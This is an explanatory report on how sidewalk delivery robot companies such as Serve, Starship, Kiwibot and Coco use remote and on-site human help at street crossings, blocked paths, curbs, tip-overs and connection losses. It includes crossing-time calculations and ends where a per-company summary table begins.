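# When sidewalk delivery robots call for human help: crossings, blocked paths and other triggers

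## What companies say about street crossings

Sidewalk delivery robots are small wheeled vehicles that carry food and other goods to customers. They usually drive themselves for most of a trip and rely on people for the rest. People help either remotely, through the robot's cameras, or by going out to a robot that is stuck or damaged.

At a street crossing, a sidewalk robot enters the path of cars, and the companies that run these robots have long treated crossings differently from the rest of the trip. Some require a person to take charge of every crossing (a planned handover), even when the robot's sensors show a clear road. Others leave the decision to the software and bring in a remote supervisor, who watches or assists robots over a mobile network, only when the robot sends a help request, a signal that it cannot or should not go on. The difference matters when a company claims autonomy,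 because a robot that never sends a help request at a road may still have had a person in charge of every crossing.

### A person at every crossing

Kiwibot's small robots carry food, mainly on American college campuses. *Watch your step* (Feller, 2023) reported in March 2023 that the robots could keep to the middle of the sidewalk without help, an ability Kiwibot called "corner to corner". They needed teleoperators, people who drive the robot remotely through its cameras, to cross the street. The stated reason was that crossing carries the most risk. The software drove by default along the block, and reaching a corner triggered a planned handover to a person. The robots weighed 20 to 29 kg and moved at walking pace, and the company worked on about 25 campuses. Such a rule probably requires the least human help on a campus, where many trips hardly touch a public road.

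It is not known whether Kiwibot still follows this rule in December 2026, because no later company statement confirming or dropping it has been found. The 2023 account is best read as a record of that year's practice.

Serve Robotics, which split from Uber in 2021, is the harder case because its public claim of autonomy conflicted with its practice at crossings from the start. On 13 January 2022, the company announced that its robots had begun to complete deliveries at Level 4 "in designated areas" (Serve Robotics, 2022). A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without a person having to watch, but only within a stated set of places and conditions, which engineers call its operating domain. The company presented this as a milestone for autonomous vehicles in general and said the new robots could routinely operate without human intervention.

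Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, gave TechCrunch a more exact explanation. He said that where Serve had enabled Level 4, such as in parts of Hollywood, the remote video feed switched off and the robot carried on alone, though it could ask for help if it met something unexpected. He added that the robots "turn video on while crossing intersections". The Spoon, a food technology news site, noticed that a human driver intervenes at a crosswalk light in the video that accompanied the announcement.

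As far as Serve's own descriptions go, the robots on the first Level 4 deliveries drove themselves between streets and had a person attending when they crossed one. This is consistent with a Level 4 claim, which covers only the operating domain, because a company may define that domain to end at the curb.

Eight months later, Serve said its policy required a human operator to monitor and assist the robot at every intersection, according to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022). Kashani said the robots typically ran on their own except at intersections and blockades. The handover at intersections was planned, because the policy applied whether or not the robot had difficulty there.

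Serve's later statements are less specific. In Sherwood News' *A day in the life of an Nvidia-backed food-delivery robot*, from 2024, company spokeswoman Aduke Thelwell said that robots facing an ambiguous situation "raise their hand" and ask a supervisor for guidance. The article's examples are a blocked path and a construction zone. Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*, an article on Serve's Miami fleet, reports that remote operators supervise the robots and take over with a game controller in certain situations.

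The most careful wording is in Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Serve wrote that remote supervisors can assist robots "when necessary, such as at intersection crossings", or when robots cannot navigate certain conditions. Elsewhere it wrote that supervisors help in "specific, predefined situations". The first phrase suggests help as the need arises, but the second suggests a list drawn up in advance, which a planned handover would require. It is therefore unclear whether a person still takes part in every crossing, in most of them, or only in those that give the robot trouble. At the end of 2025, with more than 2,000 robots in its fleet, Serve still gave crossings as its first example of when supervisors help.

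Serve also qualifies its Level 4 claim more in the filing than it did in the 2022 announcement. It says its robots can drive without a supervisor overseeing their movement "in certain environments", and that Level 4 robots in general can operate without people "for periods of time". The company says the benefit is that one supervisor can look after several deliveries at once. This gives Serve a commercial reason to want fewer attended crossings, since two robots that share a supervisor would both need that person if they reached roads at the same time.

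By the summer of 2026, Serve's explanation of when people help its robots no longer mentioned crossings. *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), written by the company's head of safety, says that trained supervisors are available to step in when needed. Its typical example is a robot that flags a spot it cannot get through and receives corrective guidance. The article is a general account of safety that leaves out a good deal else, so the omission of crossings does not show that Serve has ended the rule. Still, Serve's statements since 2022 have moved from describing a person at every intersection towards describing a person when the robot needs one. Serve has not given a date for the change, if it has made it.

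Serve can also send a robot around a dangerous road instead of relying on a supervisor. MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of the company, told a conference audience that engineers spend significant time working out whether a robot is safe enough to cross, looking at everything from the pedestrian signal to the state of the ground. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares*, reported from the same talk that Serve had tuned its cautious routing in Los Angeles to intersections with heavy, fast traffic, and that this routing did not suit Miami Beach, where drivers tend to cruise. A robot that avoids an intersection needs no supervisor there, so counts of human help do not include these detours.

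### The software decides when, the map decides where

Starship Technologies, whose robots are the size of a picnic cooler, maps an area before service begins and marks the only points where its robots may cross. In an undated answer to customers, Starship says that the robot then looks for oncoming traffic, obeys signals, and stays put if there is doubt about whether it is safe to go. People therefore choose the crossing points weeks or months ahead, leaving the timing of each crossing to the robot's software.

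Starship added detail in two posts in September 2022. *Robots ‘in the wild’* (2022) calls road crossings the most complex task the robots face, because fast vehicles can come from several directions. *Robots and road users* (2022) includes zebra crossings, traffic lights and unmarked places among the approved crossing points, and says the sensors can detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. If a vehicle is near, the robot keeps waiting. Sometimes it sets off, detects a car and reverses to the curb, which the company describes as normal.

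Starship's *Do I need to stop at zebra crossings for a robot?*, another undated answer, shows how far this caution goes. British drivers must stop for pedestrians at a zebra crossing, a striped crossing without signals, but need not stop for a robot. Starship writes that even if they do, the robot will probably not cross, since it can detect the car. At crossings with signals, a robot without arms cannot press the button, so passers-by sometimes press it, though in some areas Starship's robots already communicated directly with the traffic lights in 2022.

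Starship says its robots wait when in doubt, which is neither a planned handover nor quite a request for help. These statements do not say what happens if the road never clears. A remote worker would presumably step in, but the company's descriptions of that role are hard to reconcile. Starship tells the public that its robots are "constantly monitored by a remote assistant", while Electro Optics' *Giving machine vision to grocery deliver robots* describes them as Level 4 and more than 99 percent autonomous, with human assistants on standby in case a robot calls on them.

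Both texts probably date from around 2023, since each gives a total of more than four million deliveries and Feller gave 3.5 million in March of that year. The dates therefore do not support the idea that Starship moved from constant monitoring to standby as its robots improved. More likely, "monitored" means that staff receive status information from many robots at once, not that someone watches each camera feed. Starship put its crossings at more than 140,000 a day but has not said how many a person attends. If each took 20 seconds of one person's undivided attention, an assumed figure, the total would be nearly 780 hours a day, or close to a hundred eight-hour shifts with no breaks. A company could pay for that, but it would then have little use for software that decides when to cross.

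### When the person was driving anyway

Coco Robotics started in Los Angeles in 2020 with robots that remote pilots drove for the whole trip, so for a long time the robots had no need to call for help at crossings. Zach Rash, its chief executive, told Auto Futures that earlier companies had spent years and billions of dollars on autonomy research without any major deployment. He said Coco would instead rely on pilots to serve merchants immediately, while using the growing fleet to train its autopilot. Coco's operators were still steering with Xbox controllers in 2024, according to Sherwood News.

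That default has changed, at least for new machines. On 26 February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) launched its Coco 2 robot and described it as the shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the robot drives itself instead of relying on remote drivers, and that it may also use streets and bike lanes, where the law allows, at up to 13 mph.

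Robots described as fully autonomous can still rely on people. Coco Robotics' product page, *Ultra Low Cost Purpose Built Autonomous Vehicles*, lists human oversight alongside mapping and neural networks as part of how its vehicles get around. The economics point to fewer people per robot, rather than none. In *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Asplund interviewed the company's leaders for the research firm Sacra about a market in which delivery platforms pay drivers about $50 billion a year. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a summary drawn partly from that interview, compares Coco's operators to air traffic controllers who step in for unusual cases and then move on to another robot.

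Coco has switched from human drivers to software by default, with a person as backup. It is unclear whether the software or a person now approves each crossing, and how many of the older, piloted robots are still in use.

In Helsinki, the company has removed one reason its robots need a person at the curb. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Swarco, a maker of traffic systems, had built a feature that lets robots "press" the crosswalk button virtually. The partners were also working on a system that would let a waiting robot detect a crowd of pedestrians and have the lights extend the crossing time. With a connection to the signal, a robot can confirm that it has the right to go, but not that a driver turning right has noticed it.

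*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) gives no evidence for the headline published above it on 6 December 2026, which claimed that remote staff steered Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul "through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". The article states in general terms that robots of this kind hand over control at a crowded crosswalk or a blocked path. It also reports a figure from Woowa Brothers, the company that operates the food delivery app Baemin, but that figure doesn't show whether staff or the robots themselves handle the crossings.

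The figure counts against the headline. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reported that the robots covered 99.2 percent of their travel distance without human intervention. The remaining 0.8 percent is eight metres in every kilometre. If staff steered the robots across every road and never intervened elsewhere, a robot could meet a 12-metre road only about once every 1.5 km, which is hard to believe of the Gangnam district, where the service runs. The headline could still be right if Woowa Brothers does not count help at crossings as intervention. Nothing suggests that it leaves such help out, and Baemin is better listed as an operator without a clear public statement on crossings.

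### How road width and traffic speed set the limit

Starship's 90-metre figure helps explain why some roads are suitable for a robot to cross on its own and others are not. The figures below are an illustration, not any company's crossing rule.

A robot moving at 1.8 metres per second, about Starship's 4 mph, needs 12 ÷ 1.8, or about 6.7 seconds, to cross a 12-metre road with no signal. If a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) comes into range 90 metres away just as the robot leaves the curb, and the driver neither brakes nor swerves, the car also reaches the crossing point in about 6.7 seconds, leaving no margin. At 40 mph, the car arrives after about 5 seconds, when the robot has gone 9 metres and still has 3 to go.

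In general, a robot that never turns back can safely start only if

road width ÷ robot speed + safety margin < detection distance ÷ car speed.

The margin has to cover the time the software takes to recognise the car and estimate its speed, the time the robot takes to accelerate from rest, and the extra time its back end needs to clear the lane. Two seconds is a convenient round number. With that margin, the widest road that meets the condition gets narrower quickly as traffic speed increases.

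| Car speed | Time to cover 90 m | Widest road, no margin | Widest road, 2-second margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 10.1 s | 18.1 m | 14.5 m |
| 25 mph | 8.1 s | 14.5 m | 10.9 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 s | 12.1 m | 8.5 m |
| 40 mph | 5.0 s | 9.1 m | 5.5 m |
| 50 mph | 4.0 s | 7.2 m | 3.6 m |

With the margin included, the robot can safely cross the 12-metre road when traffic moves at 20 mph, but not at 25 mph. Even with no margin, it would have to detect cars about 119 metres away to cross the same road in front of 40 mph traffic.

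The 90 metres is also a best case, since Starship says "up to". A parked van or a bend in the road may reduce the robot's view to 40 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in 3 seconds. In that time, with no safety margin, the robot can cross a road 5.4 metres wide, about the width of a residential street. A faster robot spends less time in the road. Kashani (2026), in *Building Robots in Public*, gave a speed of 3 to 5 mph for Serve's robots, which would take between 8.9 and 5.4 seconds to cross 12 metres. Serve's current model can reach 11 mph and would cross in 2.4 seconds, but a robot weighing about 200 pounds is a danger to people on the far sidewalk if it arrives at that speed.

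Starship's robots can reverse, which considerably shortens the longest time they need to reach a curb. The worst position is the middle of the road, where either curb is 6 metres, or 3.3 seconds, away. A car travelling at 40 mph and first detected at 90 metres leaves the robot 1.7 seconds to notice it, stop and choose a direction. That margin is tight but no longer hopeless. However, traffic may have filled the lane behind the robot while it was monitoring the road ahead.

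At a crossing with a signal, a red light holds the cars, so the robot only has to finish before the light changes. Width still matters, since a 20-metre road takes 11 seconds to cross at 1.8 metres per second, plus any delay in starting. Feller reported that robots in a 2022 Detroit trial had trouble with a wide road on their route where the walk signal was too short and the robots could not get onto the median. They therefore had to cross the full width at once instead of in two stages.

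A remote supervisor does not change these numbers much. The supervisor looks through the robot's cameras, from the same height and past the same parked van, and sees farther than the software only if the video shows a distant car that the software has not yet detected. On a wide, fast road without a signal, the solutions are a different crossing point, better sensors or a faster robot. This is presumably why Starship maps its crossing points before sending robots out, and why Serve, as Streeter describes, considers risk when choosing routes.

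### Whether a person makes the crossing safer

Kiwibot said it used teleoperators because crossing streets is the most dangerous thing its robots do. Kashani saw the same danger as a reason not to rely on remote driving for safety. He told TechCrunch in January 2022 that doing so requires a mobile network that never fails and operators who never make a mistake, and that a company cannot consistently have either. He asked what happens if a robot needs human attention and the video is late or the connection is lost.

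The point about delay is a strong one on a road. A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres a second, so a supervisor whose video is half a second old sees the car almost 7 metres behind its true position. Streeter puts human response time at less than a second for someone who is paying attention and up to two seconds for someone distracted. With half a second of delay and one to two seconds of reaction, the car covers 20 to 34 of the 90 metres in the example before a command starts back to the robot. According to Sacra's summary, Coco hands control to a person in under 300 milliseconds, during which the same car moves about 4 metres at most. That is fast, but it covers only the handover, and a person who has just received a robot in the middle of a road still has to work out what is going on.

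In September 2022, a Serve robot in Los Angeles stopped at police tape. Bystanders lifted the tape and waved it on, and the operator, who had taken over because the robot was at an intersection, drove it through. Kashani said that people "make a lot of mistakes" and that the company needed to rely more on AI. The incident shows that a supervisor can undo a robot's correct decision, but not how often this happens, and the mistake was about a police cordon rather than traffic. Serve later wrote in its annual report that robots that depend mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people err.

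Serve has built this view into its robot. If a supervisor unintentionally puts the robot at risk of a collision, automatic emergency braking overrides the command and stops it. The braking runs on board, so it needs no network, and a separate mechanical brake stops the robot if power or computing fails. This is a good safeguard against late video, provided that stopping is safe.

Stopping is nearly always safe on a sidewalk, but it may not be in a traffic lane. Emergency braking keeps the robot from driving into something, but it does little to stop a car from hitting the robot, and a robot that brakes halfway across stays in the car's path. AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot* lists a low-speed collision between a Serve robot and a Waymo robotaxi at a West Hollywood intersection in December 2024. A lost connection creates the same difficulty. If a robot needs a person to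 drive it across the road and the signal drops halfway, it has to stop there or finish alone. So any robot that a person sends into a road ought to be able to complete the crossing, or retreat, without that person. Kashani seems to be right about this, and it weakens the case for remote driving as a substitute for good software.

Kashani's objection applies to people who must react in time, but a supervisor can help with a crossing without driving the robot. In the strongest version of the case for human help, the robot waits at the curb, out of everyone's way, while the supervisor looks at the road and approves the start. The robot then crosses using its own sensors and brakes. This is remote guidance, and network delay matters far less here than in remote driving. If the video freezes, the supervisor withholds approval and the delivery is late. Delayed video can still mislead the supervisor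 if the delay isn't apparent.

This arrangement also provides two checks instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly accepts one in a thousand dangerous gaps in traffic and the supervisor one in a hundred. If both must agree before the robot moves, and their mistakes are independent, they would together accept only one dangerous gap in 100,000, so even a fairly careless supervisor would be worth having.

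People may also be good at the judgments that are hard for software. Starship wrote in its September 2022 post that humans have an amazing ability to judge when it is safe to cross, drawing on hundreds or thousands of cues without thinking about it. Its robots stay at the curb when a driver has stopped for them at a zebra crossing, whereas a person would usually see that the driver is waiting. The same goes for a police officer directing traffic against the lights. Despite its doubts about human oversight, Serve writes in its annual report that machines able to call on occasional human support take much less time and money to build than fully autonomous ones, and it singles out "high consequence safety-critical decisions" as the place for that support. Crossing a road is about as clear an example of such a decision as a sidewalk robot meets. But the passage is mostly about the cost and speed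 of development, as was Rash's defence of piloted robots at Coco, and neither shows that supervised crossings are safer.

The argument from two checks is weakest where it assumes that the supervisor and the software make unrelated mistakes. Both look through the same cameras, so a van that hides a car from one will often hide it from the other. A supervisor who has approved two hundred clear crossings since the morning is also likely to approve the next one without much thought, especially when other robots are waiting. If the screen already shows that the robot has judged the road clear, the supervisor may do little more than repeat that judgment. At the police tape the two did disagree, and the person prevailed. A supervisor's value at a crossing therefore depends on how many robots that supervisor has to watch, and companies are trying to raise that number.

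Comparing crossings that people approved with crossings that robots made alone, on similar roads, would largely settle the question. Serve has run both kinds of operation and may well have the records, but its public statements on safety do not include such a comparison. In September 2022 Kashani said that people would keep making these decisions "until we are confident enough" that the robots did not need them to. More than three years later, the company's annual report still listed intersection crossings as an example of where its supervisors help.

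## What companies say about blocked paths, curbs, tip-overs and interference

A robot that stops away from the road is usually safe where it is, so a company can let the software try a few things before involving a person. The triggers for human help vary more than they do at crossings, and companies describe them less exactly. A fallen scooter, a snowbank, a high curb or a passer-by who tips the robot over can each stop it. A remote supervisor can often deal with the scooter, but someone has to go out to a robot that is lying on its side.

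### Serve's two levels of response

Serve has published the most explicit account. In June 2026, Streeter sorted events by severity and described a response for each level. At the lower level, a robot detects that it is in an "untraversable or safety-constrained state", which presumably means that it has no way forward or that its safety rules forbid the available routes. The robot flags the condition, a remote supervisor gives it corrective guidance, and the event is not escalated.

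When a robot detects an impact, it immediately escalates the event to the higher level and sends supporting context with the alert. A supervisor reviews the event first and, if necessary, passes it to an incident response team, which decides whether to intervene and whether to retrieve the robot. Staff from several departments then assess the incident. Before the robot returns to service, they look for the root cause, make any fixes and reconsider how much risk the company should accept.

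This ranking follows the harm an event might have done, regardless of how stuck the robot is. A robot that clips a stroller is a higher-severity case even if it could easily roll on, while one trapped behind a dumpster for half an hour is lower-severity. That order is sensible for safety, but Streeter does not explain what happens in lower-severity cases when the supervisor's guidance fails.

Serve Robotics writes in its annual report that robots need physical assistance "on less frequent occasions", for example when the battery is too low for the trip home or the robot has been damaged. A nearby team member then goes out to repair or return it. A team member probably also goes out when a supervisor cannot free a robot, although Serve does not list that case.

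It is also unclear what counts as an impact. Streeter writes that Serve's robots brake at roughly 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, to match pedestrians, bicycles and cars. If the software detected impacts only from how sharply the robot slowed, its threshold would have to be above 0.5 g, or every hard stop would register as a crash. A person who trips over a parked robot could easily jolt it less than that. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect some gentler contacts, but Serve has not said which sensors it uses to identify an impact. The sensors can also fail. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, three internal sensors failed at once on a Serve robot that hit a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026.

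### Going around before asking

Serve Robotics' undated page *Accessibility* says that its robots slow down around people, favour clear and wide paths, and reroute "whenever possible" when a sidewalk is congested or blocked. If space is tight, a robot gives way or looks for another safe route. It may pull off the sidewalk so that someone with a wheelchair or stroller does not have to move. Remote operators can step in when a situation needs help. This suggests that a robot yields, then reroutes, and asks an operator for help only if neither works, but Serve gives no fixed order for these steps and no time limit for any of them.

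Kiwibot, which now operates as Robot.com, describes a similar sequence in an undated explanation of how its robots navigate. It says that a robot can dodge an obstacle or plan a new route when the assigned one is impossible, and that it asks a supervisor to intervene in some unusual cases. The robot works out several paths before it leaves and sends an alert if something unexpected turns up on one of them, and a team on site can assist. Kiwibot claims more autonomy here than in its earlier "corner to corner" account but gives more reasons for calling a person, so its earlier claim that only crossings needed one was probably a simplification.

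A detour that adds 200 metres takes nearly two minutes at 1.8 metres per second, which may well be longer than a supervisor needs to look at the video and approve a gap beside a parked van. If the detour uses the opposite sidewalk, the robot also has to cross the street and come back. Under the policy Serve described in 2022, a person attended every intersection, so avoiding one help request could have led to two planned handovers. Rerouting first makes most sense where the alternative path stays on the same side of the road, as it often does on a campus.

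Starship Technologies describes the broadest trigger for human help. It says in its help pages that a robot slows down when an object is beside it and stops when one is in front, then either goes around or waits for the way to clear. In an answer about blind pedestrians, the company adds that if a robot stops "for any reason", a remote assistant is notified and can take control.

Taken literally, this would mean about 87 notifications a minute, day and night, from road crossings alone if a robot paused at the curb before each one. That rate is based on the same pages' figure of about 125,000 Starship crossings a day, which is somewhat lower than the company has claimed elsewhere. Most of the notifications are therefore probably routine status updates that an assistant can ignore until the robot has stood still for too long, though Starship does not say how long that is.

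Starship's robots seemed to call for help in fewer situations in their early years. Michigan Public (2017) reported that a robot called for help when it encountered something it could not interpret, such as an unfamiliar driveway or a parked car with flashing lights. A person, possibly in Estonia, could then look through the robot's cameras and work out what to do.

A trigger based on confusion is harder to build than one based on stopping, because the software has to detect that it may be misreading a scene. Serve's Burk Chun described a robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat, Lichtenberg reported. A simple timer that calls for help when the robot hasn't moved for a while would catch that case, but it wouldn't catch one where the software misreads a scene and the robot keeps driving.

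Avride, which develops delivery robots and self-driving cars, has tried to deal with that second problem by using a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images in words. According to the company's account in The Robot Report, the model runs in the cloud and processes images from the robot's cameras. In Avride's example, a robot gave way on its own to first responders moving a gurney. Meanwhile, the model flagged the scene as unusual and brought in a remote assistant to monitor it before anything had gone wrong. The robot did not have to stop or request help first.

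This helps explain why Avride can tell the public that its robots need no continuous oversight and that staff can take control in an "extraordinary situation". Software monitors continuously and selects what people see. The gurney is a well-chosen example, but it does not show how many strange scenes the model misses or how often it calls an assistant unnecessarily.

### Obstacles that stay on the map

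Coco tries to plan routes that avoid obstacles. In the interview with Asplund, Rash described a live map the company uses for this, which shows how crowded each stretch of sidewalk gets by hour and day, whether a car is blocking it, whether there is construction, and whether a nearby traffic light is out. The robots update the map as they drive. Jones reports that Coco also tracks congested areas in real time for its Coco 2 robots.

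Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reported that Coco sorts each obstacle on this map into a category and sets how long its entry lasts. A toppled e-scooter might stay on the map for six hours and active construction for a week. The next robot to pass checks whether the obstacle is still there, and the system may extend the entry if it is.

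Suppose a scooter blocks a sidewalk for six hours and a robot is due to pass every 20 minutes. Without a shared map, 18 robots would meet the scooter, and each might need a supervisor. A shared map would let the 17 robots after the first take another route.

Robots sent another way cannot check whether the scooter is still there. If its owner picks it up after ten minutes, the fleet could avoid an empty sidewalk for most of six hours, so some robots have to pass close enough to look. Coco also gets corrections from BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people that receives Coco's obstacle data. The app's users can report that an obstacle has been cleared, which updates Coco's routing.

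Coco wants each operator to look after more robots, which gives it a strong reason to prevent stalls. On a page about its teams, the company lists a higher "robot-to-pilot ratio" as an aim of its autonomy work. Rash told Asplund that an operator could handle ten robots at a time once interventions became rare enough. At that ratio, a robot stuck at a blocked sidewalk could delay the other nine, and Rash said the product would not be usable if one stall made each of the others lose five minutes.

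Serve also uses maps where it has them. Streeter writes that the maps can include construction zones and enclosed spaces, and that the robots combine them with live sensor data. Construction is still likely to require human help, as Serve's 2024 examples suggest, because a work site can change within a day.

Crowds are harder to map, and a robot cannot push through them. Serve's robots slow down where there are many pedestrians, and Starship's go around people or wait. This is appropriate on a sidewalk, but it means a steady stream of people leaving a stadium can hold a robot in place for a long time. None of the companies has said how long a robot waits in a crowd before it calls someone. A supervisor who then joins can look for a gap or choose another street, but must also yield to pedestrians. Serve says the same safety standards apply whether the robot is driving itself or has an operator's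 support.

### Curbs and missing ramps

A remote supervisor can do little to help a robot at a high curb, because steering does not increase its ground clearance. It helps more to design suitable wheels and choose a suitable route beforehand.

Starship's robots handle ordinary curbs mechanically. Their six wheels are on bogies, which are pivoting mounts that let the wheels still on the ground push the leading pair up the step. Starship says this design lets the robots go up and down curbs, but it doesn't give a maximum height.

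Some curbs are too high for almost any small robot. Rash told Gioino that the old sidewalks around Abbot Kinney, a Venice Beach neighbourhood and Coco's most difficult market, have 14-inch curbs and no curb cuts, the small ramps between sidewalk and road. As a rough rule, a wheel pushed against a step can roll over it only if the step is lower than the wheel's radius, so a simple cart would need wheels more than 28 inches across, about the size of a bicycle's, to climb a 14-inch curb.

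Coco responded by building directions specifically for robots, which differ from those for cars and pedestrians. Structural problems stay in its map until the city repairs them. The company also used its data to identify three places where new curb cuts would connect the whole neighbourhood, and Los Angeles installed them. Each repaired ramp removes a possible reason for any company's robots, or people in wheelchairs, to get stuck.

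Serve's robots also record missing curb cuts and hidden potholes, and the company shares these records with cities. Serve has not described what a robot does at a curb it cannot climb. The "untraversable" state in Streeter's account would naturally include this situation, and the supervisor would probably tell the robot to turn back. Dropping off a curb by mistake is more serious, because the robot may be unable to get back up from the road, and the supervisor then has to find the nearest ramp while cars go past.

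### Snow, ice and flooding

In bad weather, companies often decide whether to run the robots before any leave. Starship says that it operates in almost all conditions but may pause service when the weather is exceptionally bad, and that after significant snowfall it may wait until the sidewalks have been swept. This is a trigger because people change what the robots do, but it affects a whole service area and no robot has to request help. Pausing service during a snowstorm also avoids the trips most likely to need help, which can only raise a fleet's autonomy figures.

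The two Coco executives in Asplund's interview gave different impressions of how much weather affects the robots. Daniel Singer, the chief business officer, said that rain, sleet, snow and high wind make no difference to ground robots, but he was comparing them with drones, which have much more difficulty with wind. Rash included big snowbanks and flooding among the conditions that Coco's map tracks, so snow evidently affects the route. A robot may be able to drive through falling snow but not past the heap that a plough leaves across a curb ramp.

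Streeter acknowledges that snow and ice in Chicago pose different challenges from Miami's afternoon thunderstorms. Serve studies local conditions before it launches in a city and introduces robots in stages. It has also improved the water resistance of its third-generation model. These preparations leave unclear what happens to a robot that is already a mile from its depot when the sidewalk freezes.

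Ice can be almost invisible to a camera, and a supervisor watching the video may see only dark pavement. The first sign may be that the wheels turn without moving the robot as far as they should. Software can detect this by comparing wheel rotation with the robot's measured motion, but none of these companies has said publicly that it uses such a check to call for help.

### Stuck wheels, tip-overs and breakdowns

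A robot can get stuck on a clear path. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a Starship robot kept far to the right, following the American convention for sharing a path, and its wheels went off the edge. Driving down the middle would have been safer for the robot but more annoying for other people using the path.

A supervisor can sometimes drive a robot out of this position if enough wheels still have grip. However, Starship deliberately gives its supervisors a lower-resolution video feed and obscures it further to conceal the identity of passers-by. The feed is probably adequate for choosing between two paths, but it is less suitable for judging whether a wheel is resting on grass or hanging in the air.

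Kiwibot has a different kind of specialist for mechanical trouble. *The Unseen Saviors of Robotic Delivery* describes a remote service desk where engineers receive alerts from robots and work out, for example, which system is at fault when a robot is "not moving fluidly". Sending this alert to an engineer makes sense, because a supervisor with a controller could do little about a failing motor. In *Are robots safe for pedestrians?* (June 2022), Kiwibot had already promised both remote and on-site support for each robot. On-site support is easier to provide on a campus than across a city.

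How these people divide the work is less clear from the outside. Sodexo, the catering company that offers the service at Georgia College, says in its *Frequently asked questions* for students that supervisors take control of a Kiwibot "if a warning or a critical event occurs", but it defines neither term. A tip-over would surely count as critical, yet taking control of an overturned robot would not set it upright.

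None of the companies has explained how it handles tip-overs specifically. Detecting one should be easy. Serve's robots, for example, carry an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that can register tilt and acceleration. A fall might also count as an impact under Streeter's scheme and go straight to a supervisor, but someone still has to lift the robot.

A robot's weight affects whether passers-by can safely set it upright. The Kiwibot on the Georgia College page weighs about 45 pounds empty and Starship's robot about 83, so one or two people could set either upright. Serve's robot weighs around 200 pounds, and a stranger who tries to lift it alone may be hurt. A Starship robot sounds a loud siren if somebody tries to pick it up, even to help. Serve puts a customer service number on its robots in raised lettering and braille, and staff are available during operating hours. A passer-by can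 call for help even if the robot has not detected that it is in trouble.

Starship, Serve and Coco say little about field retrieval, which means sending a worker to right, repair or collect a robot, and none promises a response time. If a Starship robot breaks down, it comes to a safe stop and a team member collects it "as quickly as possible". Serve sends workers when a robot is damaged or low on battery, and its incident team decides whether to retrieve a robot after an impact. Coco told the Chicago Tribune, in an article republished as Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, that its team retrieved a robot immediately after one such crash, but it was describing a single incident, not a general rule.

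Serve's annual report gives a rough idea of how few people may be available to give such help. At the end of 2025 the company had more than 2,000 robots and 380 employees, about 49 percent of them in operations. That is around 186 operations staff, or one for every 11 robots, before allowing for shifts, days off and their other jobs. Contractors could add to the number, and not every robot is out at once, but Serve clearly still has too few people for physical assistance to be common.

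### Lifting, theft and deliberate blocking

Companies say more about theft than about other interference, perhaps because customers and investors ask about it. Starship's siren sounds if someone tries to lift, damage or break into the robot. The company says its monitoring will detect improper conduct immediately, its team can respond quickly, and it reports theft and vandalism to the authorities. In 2017, Michigan Public reported that an operator could also speak to a would-be thief through the robot.

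Serve's outdoor robots have alarms, communication features and more than one real-time location tracker to deter vandals and help recover stolen robots. The company's accessibility page also mentions monitoring for unexpected motion to prevent unsafe movement. The same monitoring could in principle detect someone dragging a robot away. In every case, the remote worker can watch, speak, gather evidence and send someone, but cannot drive the robot out if it has been loaded into a van.

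Rash told Asplund that Coco had seen almost no vandalism over millions of miles. He said this was because the robots do not stay on the street overnight, they have cameras, a speaker and a microphone, and somebody is always watching. He added that people generally did not kick the robots over for fun, since a robot carries a neighbour's dinner from a local restaurant.

Chicago city records reported by Government Technology list three "flipped" Serve robots in December 2025, two of them stationary and one on a delivery. They also list a Coco robot "recovered" from a canal the previous July, but do not establish how it got into the water. A few incidents do not disprove a claim about rates, but they do show that a company needs a plan for such events even if they are rare.

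Rash's point about constant watching may also become weaker as Coco's software improves. An operator who drives one robot will see a person reach for it, but an operator with ten may be helping another robot at that moment, so the machine has to raise the alert. Starship's siren works whether or not anyone is watching, so it protects a large fleet better.

Deliberate blocking is harder to detect than lifting. If a teenager stands in front of a robot and moves whenever it moves, the sensors register a pedestrian in the way, just as they would in a crowd, and the robot yields. Under Starship's rule, the stop would notify an assistant, who could recognise what was happening and perhaps speak up. The other companies' general offers of help would presumably apply too, but none of these companies mentions blocking as a reason for a call.

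### When the connection drops

A lost connection is the only trigger a robot cannot report, because its help requests travel over the same mobile network as the supervisor's video. The company's servers have to detect that the robot has stopped communicating.

Of these companies, only Kiwibot appears to list the problem explicitly. Its service desk deals with robots that become disconnected from the company's cloud platform. Kiwibot also says that Level 4 driving requires good connectivity, a GPS signal and a map that allows safe navigation. When these conditions are not fully met, the robot needs a supervisor.

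That rule works well for a GPS failure or a gap in the map, since the supervisor can still locate the robot through its cameras, but it works badly for a poor connection, which limits the supervisor too. A weak signal may carry a short message but not live video, so the supervisor could tell the robot to wait but not drive it. With no signal, only the on-site team can help. Kiwibot does not say whether a disconnected robot stops at once or continues to a safe place.

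Serve Robotics warns investors in its annual report that connectivity issues could contribute to safety incidents, but it does not list a lost signal among the failures that trigger its robots' mechanical brake. This omission makes sense because a robot that drives itself can finish a quiet block without a supervisor, and stopping in a doorway or on a narrow sidewalk would create a new obstruction. The robot would need a place to wait before the next point where it might require help. Serve's anti-theft trackers could then help staff find it, if at least one still had a signal.

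### Triggers by company

The table below shows what companies have said publicly about each trigger. "None found" means that the search found no specific public statement, though the company may have an internal procedure or a description in a patent or job advertisement. Cartken, another maker of delivery robots, is marked "none found" for every trigger. "General only" means that a company says in general terms that it offers human help, without naming the trigger.

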